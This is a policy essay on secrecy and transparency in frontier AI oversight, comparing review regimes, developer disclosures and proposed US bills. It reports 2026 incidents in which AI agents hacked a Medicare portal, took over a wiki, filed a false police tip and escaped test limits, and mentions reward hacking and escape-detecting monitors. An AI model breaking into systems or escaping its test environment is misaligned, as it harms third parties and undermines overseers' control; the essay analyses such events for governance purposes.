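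Candour does not require total secrecy. NASA removes the names from pilots' reports and publishes many of them so other pilots can learn from the mistakes. The Environmental Protection Agency kept its new tests secret while the legal limits on pollution stayed public.

The need to keep a finding secret also usually fades. Once the utilities in the example have repaired their pumps, officials can say what the model did and why they delayed its release. A secrecy rule with an expiry date would allow time for repairs without hiding the decision permanently. Some findings would need longer protection, particularly those about biological weapons, because a software update can't fix human vulnerability to disease.

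### The precedent of export control

Export control has long combined public thresholds with secret methods. De Mooy points to rules on encryption, which set limits by key length, and on computing hardware, which set limits by performance. Companies could work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes the same division for frontier AI. Officials would publish a screen based on computing power or broad types of capability, update it as models change, and keep the detailed hacking tests secret.

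Current rules on AI chips show how precise a public threshold can be. One of them is a score of 4,800, which a company calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is:

989 × 16 = 15,824

Anyone with the published specifications can calculate that the chip is well above the limit, but no one can make a similar calculation for the threshold in the American release review.

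Companies can more easily avoid a regulatory threshold when the government publishes it. After the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed versions of its chips for Chinese customers that fell just below one of the limits. The Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later. An AI developer could similarly stop training a model just short of a published compute threshold.

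A published capability threshold would be harder to exploit in this way. A developer that avoided review by making its model worse at hacking would have done much of what the government wanted. The danger is that the developer would train the model to fail the government's test while keeping the ability. Keeping the test questions secret helps prevent that, but there is little added benefit in hiding which kind of ability the government considers dangerous.

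However, export control is a poor model for openness about individual decisions. The law generally keeps companies' licence applications confidential, and the June letter to Anthropic was a private export-control measure. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual law on court review of agency decisions. De Mooy is right that companies have some rights of appeal, but they usually appeal within the Commerce Department. Export control is therefore a useful precedent for publishing thresholds, but much less useful for explaining or challenging how officials apply them.

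### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable. She offers five questions to distinguish a review governed by rules from one that depends on officials' discretion. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer all of them.

| Question | What De Mooy wants | What the public knew in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
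| What makes a model covered? | Unclassified categories of ability, a standard of evidence and a description of how the NSA director decides | The test concerns advanced cyber capabilities, but its threshold is classified |
| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, then release unless officials invoke a specific legal power | Up to 30 days, with no published starting point or rule for extensions |
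| Who gets early access? | Published criteria for eligibility | Officials clear partners drawn from developers' customer lists, by unpublished criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Written reasons, a way to satisfy officials and an appeal to another authority | No published appeal, and the order itself creates no enforceable rights |
| What will the public learn? | Yearly statistics, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of restrictions | No published commitment to disclose anything |

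The government comes closest to fully answering how long a review will last, but even on that question the GPT-5.6 case is discouraging. For about two weeks, OpenAI could offer the model only to selected customers, and nobody had published how officials would decide when to end the restriction. De Mooy wants every review to end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as release with conditions or a limited delay to gather evidence, with written reasons for each.

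Her questions are a good test of fairness, but some of her answers would change how much protection the review gives. Automatic release after the deadline would protect developers from endless delay, but a dangerous model could go on sale because CAISI was too busy to finish the review. A longer maximum period for the few most alarming models might be a better compromise, provided officials had to explain the extension.

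De Mooy also thinks a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether the review will cover its model. Developers cannot reliably predict this that early if the trigger is based on a model's abilities, so publishing the framework would still leave some uncertainty.

Under her proposals, officials who fail to report might have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures could make the review's authority lapse unless Congress renewed it. This would be hard to apply to the current scheme, which rests on an executive order and companies' consent. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan's more general conclusion that governing AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Moving the review to a civilian agency would probably help, but the June letter came from the Commerce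 Department, which is a civilian agency.

### Could supervisors of companies be just as secretive?

Officials who oversee developers could easily be more secretive than officials who review releases. A release is a public event, so customers notice when it is late or when a model disappears. If a supervisor privately tells a company to isolate its test computers, or decides not to, the public may never find out.

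In bank supervision, for example, American examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5, based on matters such as its capital, management and access to cash. A bank may not publish its rating, and the Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for examination reports. Supervisors defend this secrecy partly because news of a bad rating could cause a run, with depositors' withdrawals turning a manageable problem into a failure. They also want bankers to speak frankly.

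The rules for banks, though, are public. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* that outside auditors need to understand how bank regulators define a violation, and that the same principle applies to AI. Bank supervisors also publish formal enforcement orders and the results of yearly stress tests on the largest banks. Despite its reputation for confidentiality, bank supervision discloses far more about its rules than the American AI review does.

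Secrecy in bank supervision can delay outside scrutiny. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve published a critical review and many of the confidential records behind it. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. If investors and members of Congress had known about the findings, they could have asked why much earlier.

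The bank-run argument for secrecy applies only weakly to AI developers, which have no depositors. A bad report might lower a developer's share price or drive away customers, but it would not by itself make the company's models more dangerous. The security argument is stronger for AI than for banking, because a report on weak protection of model weights could help a thief steal them. Anonymous statistics would also reveal more about AI developers, since an average for five or ten companies might expose one of them, while a supervisor can publish averages for thousands of banks without identifying any.

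The laws on developer oversight allow a good deal of secrecy. California's public records law exempts companies' incident reports and their summaries of the risks from using models internally, and the state must anonymise its annual report on incidents. In Europe, Virkkunen announced the Commission's requests for information without naming the companies that received them. But anyone can read California's statute and the EU's AI Act and work out what developers must do and what penalties they face. California and the EU mostly keep secret what officials learn about a company, while the American review of individual models also keeps its procedure secret.

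Bank supervision has one more safeguard that frontier AI lacks. When a bank failure causes a large enough loss to the deposit insurance fund, federal law requires an inspector general to investigate the supervisors' performance and publish a report. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked the administration for an independent investigation. No American law required one, and the outside investigators who examined the incident did so at OpenAI's invitation.

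## Secrecy among developers

Officials need developers' cooperation as much as those outside investigators did. Officials who review a release test the version of the model that the developer gives them, with the developer's choice of software, safeguards and settings. They will not learn from the tests whether the company uses a more capable version internally or plans to loosen a safeguard a month after launch. Officials who oversee a developer read its logs, test results and board minutes, which contain only what somebody at the company recorded.

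Even with its legal powers of access, the European Commission will usually depend on the developer to learn which model, and which of perhaps millions of test runs, deserves attention. A developer can leave officials uninformed by hiding what it knows or by failing to find out what its own models have done, and both happened in 2026.

### What developers publish

Leading developers publish a system card with most major models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, covers the tests the company had promised in its safety framework and the models' responses to requests that break its usage policy. It also covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. For the first time, Anthropic included a detailed assessment of whether the models' aims might differ from what the company intended.

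A risk report is a newer kind of document. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, by which it meant a model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. Unlike a system card, which consists largely of results, a risk report has to make an argument, and outsiders can attack its reasoning, as METR did in 2026. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

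Many developers also publish their safety frameworks, and the law increasingly requires it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states with laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that companies often remove passages from these documents before publishing them.

In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas", including how developers acquire training data, secure their models, and test them before release. It is even harder for outsiders to track how developers use models internally. The public knows about Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 because the company chose to mention it, and another developer could have a comparable model without anyone outside knowing.

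Readers of a system card also cannot tell which tests the developer left out. Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of looking safe on a badly designed test, and the developer tries ten versions of the test. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one reassuring result is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A developer that published only its reassuring test results would mislead people about the model, even if those results were accurate. It need not intend to deceive, because engineers have good reasons to discard tests that seem broken, and a test is more likely to seem broken when its result is alarming.

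Developers also usually keep their reasons for a release private. A system card can report that a model came close to a dangerous level of ability without disclosing whether anyone at the company argued for a delay or, if so, why managers overruled them.

### How much companies disclose

The most thorough measurement of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), appeared in December 2025 and scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use and effects. One indicator covers whether outsiders could repeat the company's risk tests, and another covers how it protects its models from theft. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers gathered the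 information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models and with what effect. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

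The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. The evidence that particular companies became more secretive is better. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, disclosed the computation and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, though part of that drop may come from the new indicators.

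The index measures openness in general, so it is an imperfect guide to secrecy about danger. Disclosing a model's water use counts as much as disclosing a test of its risks. The scores are also for older models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4 and o3, for example, which their developers have since replaced. Still, IBM's score suggests that companies with middling scores could disclose much more if they wanted to. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big developers try to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

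Companies' safety frameworks also score poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. The criteria are demanding for a young field, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

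A supervisor trying to enforce these frameworks would often struggle to establish that a company had broken a promise, because of how they are worded. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". All 12 frameworks scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Several companies measured their risks against those of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a commitment. Seven frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors.

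Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written frameworks, but a company might do more or less than it wrote. They also finished before California's law took effect in January 2026, and companies may have reworded their frameworks since.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that outside assessments of whether companies keep these promises are limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. It cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had kept some better than others.

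### Months before anyone was told

The incidents of 2026 test developers' candour more directly. OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website has an unusually detailed public timeline because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets it out. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

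OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly criticised the delay, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

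The Australian government added delays of its own. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

A reporting deadline like California's starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it could have shortened only the part of OpenAI's delay that came after discovery. A company that searches its records slowly can meet such a deadline and still report an incident months after it happened.

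The Philadelphia case took almost as long. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. By then the website had marked the tip as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter kept the harm small, but Anthropic could not have counted on it.

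These two timelines do not prove deliberate concealment. Another case, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki in the spring of 2026, gives more reason to suspect it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but this does not fully answer an accusation about executives.

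The exposure seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) reports that by 5 September the company had promised a framework for reporting escapes by its agents. The email to Services Australia followed within five days. OpenAI had already known about the Medicare breach for weeks, so the press coverage may have hastened the email, though no public evidence proves this.

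### Incidents that companies published themselves

Developers have also disclosed a good deal without being caught first. In mid-September OpenAI published six incidents, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first under the company's new framework. OpenAI published four more a month later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the four "critical" but discovered and disclosed those two only months after they happened.

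A company can miss an incident even when it makes a serious effort to find it. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, found three of the four break-ins by Claude models, and announced them on 30 July. The scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting material to share with METR, and they contained the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

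Using Claude to review the transcripts was probably unavoidable at that scale, but it meant one Claude model was evaluating the behavior of other Claude models. An outside reviewer might reasonably want to repeat part of the search with another company's model.

On 9 October Anthropic published milder cases alongside the Philadelphia tip. In some, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It had briefed the White House on the cases involving American government websites and notified each agency.

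In one case, a government tester published before the developer did. On 4 August the British AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, alongside an independent report. If Anthropic had run the same test privately, it would have decided whether and when the public learned of the incident.

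Ranking developers by the number of incidents they have published would be a mistake, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts and reports what it finds will look worse than one that searches nothing. For the same reason, other developers' silence is not good evidence that their models behaved better.

### Why developers keep quiet

Developers withhold information mainly to protect trade secrets, keep dangerous details from attackers, avoid lawsuits, and escape punishment for being more candid than their competitors.

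The argument for protecting trade secrets is strongest for training data and methods. A developer may spend years and billions of dollars learning which data and techniques work, and a detailed account would let competitors copy the results cheaply. It would also help foreign laboratories that American and European supervisors have no authority over. But knowing that an agent broke into a health portal does not help anyone train a better model, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason for hiding incidents or most safety test results.

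Security justifies withholding some details of incidents. Anthropic's October report did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Organisations that a model has harmed may also want time before the news gets out. Government staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. These concerns are a reason to delay telling the public for a short time, and to tell the affected organisation immediately so that it can repair the weakness.

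Fear of lawsuits is a serious motive for secrecy but a weak justification, because the secrecy protects the company at the expense of people it may have wronged. As Wan and colleagues note, Anthropic settled one case over its training data, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A developer that publishes its data sources may give evidence to future plaintiffs, and an incident report can amount to an admission that the company's software broke into someone's computers.

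The concern about punishing candour deserves more sympathy. The escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed led to the European Commission's inquiry. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other advocacy groups cited the summer's incidents as grounds for binding federal standards. They also complained that companies "have not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models. Both responses are reasonable, but a competitor could conclude from them that publishing incidents brings investigations and new laws. That would add to the reasons it already has for not looking too hard for incidents.

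Officials could reduce this incentive without excusing harm. They could penalize concealing an incident much more heavily than the incident itself, and reduce penalties for companies that report promptly. They could also require every large developer to search its records to the same standard, so that companies that search carefully would no longer look worse than the rest.

### Remedies

Most proposed remedies work better against either concealment or ignorance.

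| Remedy | Against a developer that hides what it knows | Against a developer that has not noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to a regulator | Work if the penalties for lying are high enough | Do little unless the law also requires a search |
| Independent audits | Work if the auditors choose which records to read | Can find incidents and gaps in monitoring |
| Whistleblower protection | Works if an employee knows and is willing to talk | Does little |
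| Legal protection for outside testers | Helps with products on sale | Helps with products on sale |

Toner and Fist proposed confidential reporting, which answers the objections about trade secrets and security but requires someone competent to receive the reports. OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox for a day and a half, which would not have happened if Australia had given developers a dedicated contact with staff on duty.

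A duty to report also depends on developers detecting incidents reliably. Since its incidents, Anthropic has deployed a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to escape a test or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A regulator could require something similar and start the reporting deadline at the alert, so that a slow internal inquiry would be less able to delay the report.

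Other proposals would make companies tell the public more. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports on a measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* describes a bill that would have the commission work with other agencies to set such requirements for the largest models. Chris MacKenzie of ARI, which supports the bill, argues that transparency encourages companies to compete on safety. The transparency index gives some reason for doubt, since the biggest developers have not risen far in it despite years of public rankings, but a legal duty would not depend on companies caring about their rank.

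Audits are the most promising way to uncover what developers don't know about themselves. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was preparing records for an outside reader. Outside researchers with deep access to another developer found gaps in its monitoring of its own AI agents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices, which would cover much more than tests of a finished model.

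Some developers also accept outside scrutiny in principle. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for independent oversight and for reliable information about how companies develop and test frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint reads like a list of obligations, when some of them, including audits and comparable transparency reports, depend on steps it leaves unstated. For example, an auditor needs an agreed standard, and a safety framework full of "may consider" does not provide one. Even without such a standard, audits could establish simpler facts, such as whether a company monitors all its test runs and how long it takes to report an incident.

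Bommasani and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, which protect outside researchers who test a model in good faith from legal action by its developer. Safe harbours would add many more testers than any agency could hire. But these researchers could test only products the company already offers, so they would not have found the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

Employees can reveal what a company has decided to hide, as they did over the German wiki. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI has since introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Such a process helps when managers are unaware of a problem, but much less when they have asked employees to keep quiet about it. In that situation, California's whistleblower law protects certain safety staff who go to the authorities, but its specific protections do not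 mention employees who talk to journalists. The wiki incident became public through journalists, so legislators who want such cases to come out should at least make going to the authorities as safe and quick as going to the press.

### Disclosing how AI builds AI

Developers increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and design the next models. If this work speeds up sharply, a company could produce a much more dangerous model between two reviews or two supervisory visits, and only its own staff would know. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) therefore proposes that developers report confidentially to the federal government every three months on how far they have automated AI research and how closely people still oversee it. They would also report any material change within four business days, the deadline American securities law generally sets for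 public companies to disclose major events.

ARI wants the reports to use figures that an auditor could check. A company might report what share of its experiments ran without a person approving them, or how much of its computing power its AI agents controlled. Neither figure would reveal how to build a better model, so trade secrecy is a fairly weak objection to reporting them. It is harder to choose figures that stay informative. If agents already wrote almost all of a company's code, the share they wrote would hardly change even as they took over more important decisions about what to build.

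DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reported on the proposal in October, while the Clayton task force was working out how the government should deal with developers. The proposed reports would give officials a much earlier warning than a review that starts 30 days before release, but the public would still depend on those officials to act on it.

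## Proposals that combine the two approaches

Officials who learn from a developer's reports that something is wrong still need legal power to act. Five proposals for American legislation, all from the second half of 2026 or shortly before, combine release review with developer oversight in different proportions. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three they considered serious contenders as of December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each of these bills, none of which has become law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

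### Where the five proposals stand

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act came first. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill overriding state AI laws, and news of Mythos's hacking ability helped persuade Trahan. The draft would require developers to report on their models and submit to outside audits, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes its federal testing programme as voluntary. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody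 had formally introduced it by December.

Obernolte and Trahan instead introduced a shorter bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, in the House on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill was referred to two committees. The original version would have overridden state laws only on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte is not formally attached to the revised bill, though he and Trahan were still talking.

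Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act appeared as a discussion draft the same week. It is the only bipartisan proposal of the three, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy.

The last proposal was a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

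Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. State law will probably remain a point of dispute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft by Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws in return for a federal power to block models. Two days later, ARI and its allies wrote to Senate leaders asking for federal rules that states could add to.

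The table compares the five proposals. The FRONTIER column is based on the July bill. A dash marks a point that is unclear from the sponsors' announcements and Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE | Great American AI Act | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers it covers | Those above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for richer ones | Those with advanced models | Those with frontier models | Frontier developers, with a separate class for large ones | – |
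| Does each release need approval? | No | Yes | No licence, but models must meet federal standards | No | No |
| Powers over the company | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports and a licensed verifier | Assessment by independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Reports, outside audits and whistleblower protection | Evaluators who need no licence |
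| Who can block a model, and on what showing | Commerce Secretary, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The regulator, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary, if a release seems unacceptably dangerous | – | A court, if the government shows imminent catastrophic risk |
| What developers must publish | Frameworks, a report with each release, and redacted audits | – | Safety information, under new transparency rules | Information about frontier models | – |
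| How a developer can appeal | Quick hearing, then the federal courts in Washington | – | Sponsors promise "due process" | – | The government has to win in court first |

### Duties that grow with the company

Of these proposals, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is closest to developer oversight. Its July text sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and tell the government about serious incidents.

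The middle tier covers companies that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, and pay for an annual independent audit. Companies in the top tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must hire a private verifier licensed by the government. The verifier assesses the company continuously, including its internal use of models, and reports at least every six months.

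Because the tiers require revenue as well as spending, a start-up with $2 billion of investors' money but no revenue would have only the lightest duties, as it would under California's SB 53. Spending on security and evaluation counts towards the total, which slightly penalises careful developers. Officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law if small companies began to build dangerous models.

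The bill's definition of an incident is better than California's because it includes loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. That deadline would also have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach weeks earlier than it did.

The standard that verifiers apply is more doubtful. A company passes if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model promised $30 billion in benefits and carried a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be:

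0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

On a simple reading, this model would pass, although few people would accept a 1 percent chance of such a disaster. The verifier would also have to estimate both figures, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

The July text also does not plainly oblige a company to fix what its verifier criticises. The company must describe what it has done or intends to do in response, and the verifier must then give an opinion on whether that is enough. A company that fails to file the description faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but there appears to be no penalty for ignoring the verifier's advice unless officials write a rule requiring corrective action. This is probably why Hashim and colleagues call FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three and find no binding federal safety standards in the revised version.

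SAFE does have such standards, which federal officials would set and government evaluators based inside the companies would test models against. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as explaining that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of tests. SAFE would also let CAISI impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, and require companies to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

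These limits would share the strengths and weaknesses of the corresponding triggers. Inspectors could enforce a limit on computing power fairly easily, but it would constrain capabilities less as training methods improved. A limit on capability growth would need an agreed scale on which one model is, say, 20 percent more capable than another, and no such scale exists.

### Who has to wait while officials decide?

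The bills differ most on what happens when the government and a developer disagree about a model. Under FRONTIER, the government could act before a judge hears the case. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The company would usually get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger were too urgent. The order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could continue only with a new finding.

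Every order would have to include its basis and the conditions for ending it. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive each order. This does far better on De Mooy's five questions than the arrangement of summer 2026.

The July bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could not cite that risk in another export-control letter like the one Anthropic received, but it could still send one citing a different reason, such as access by a foreign military.

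The word "imminent" may restrain the Secretary less than it seems. The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Under a literal reading, the Secretary would need to find only that such a risk exists today, not that a disaster is close. A developer would argue for the narrower reading, and a court would have to decide which applies.

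Anthropic's bill would reverse FRONTIER's sequence by requiring the government to convince a court of the imminent risk before it could block anything. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours if necessary, but they would be ruling on disputed test results, with little technical help, while customers kept using the model. If officials are right about the danger, the public bears the risk until a judge acts, whereas under FRONTIER the developer bears the consequences of the mistake until a hearing if officials are wrong.

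Under MONITOR, a developer must wait for approval before releasing any advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The resemblance is only partial, because the current framework is legally voluntary and lacks a published standard, which a statute could supply.

### One developer under three bills

Suppose a company called Larkfield, large enough for FRONTIER's top tier, is ready to sell a model named Wren. Wren is good at finding flaws in software, and its safeguards hold up fairly well. Larkfield's engineers also use a stronger model, Heron, to design the next generation. Nobody outside the company has used Heron. Last month, it reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed.

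Under FRONTIER, Larkfield chooses Wren's launch date and publishes a report by that day. If Larkfield's verifier thinks the safeguards are inadequate, it can say so in an assessment. Larkfield then has 14 days to respond, and the verifier has another seven to judge the response. The government receives the assessment at once and the full exchange within 30 days of the assessment. Wren could be on sale throughout unless an emergency order stopped it, and a model that is merely good at finding software flaws might not justify one.

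The bill does more about Heron. Larkfield must report the escape within 72 hours, and its verifier can read the logs and question the engineers. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it has another 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who can suspend Heron's use inside the company. An order normally extends to modified versions, so Larkfield could not evade it by fine-tuning and renaming Heron.

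MONITOR would bar Larkfield from releasing Wren until an independent verifier had assessed it and the regulator had approved it. If the verifier found the safeguards too weak, Larkfield would have to improve them or give up the launch. But the approval requirement applies to release, so it would not affect Heron while Larkfield kept the model to itself. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and wanted a law to require this of every company. Such a law would affect Heron even if Larkfield did not release it.

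SAFE treats the two models alike. Government evaluators would test Heron before Larkfield's engineers could use it, and Wren before customers could buy it. Officials could then allow Heron to write code but require a person to approve each experiment it proposed. If Wren, once on sale, broke into a stranger's computer without being asked, Larkfield would be liable for the damage.

SAFE is therefore the strongest of the three on paper, and Hashim and colleagues agree, but they identify a serious weakness in its timing. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the evaluators would begin work in January 2029. At the pace of OpenAI's releases in 2026, Larkfield might have replaced Heron several times by then.

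FRONTIER would not be much quicker. Under the July text, officials have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and Larkfield would not have to hire one until a year after the first licence is issued. That also comes to about 18 months, if officials meet their deadline and license a verifier the same day. Developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks.

### Licensed private verifiers

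FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on private verifiers to do the testing that SAFE gives to officials. The idea goes back to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper starts from the problem that governments lack the knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that write their own rules do not answer to voters.

In their solution, a government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of some risk, and private regulators work out methods of achieving it and apply for a licence. Every company in the industry has to hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government then monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients don't achieve the outcome. Competition is supposed to reward private regulators for finding cheaper and better tests, and they can pay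 salaries high enough to attract people away from AI developers.

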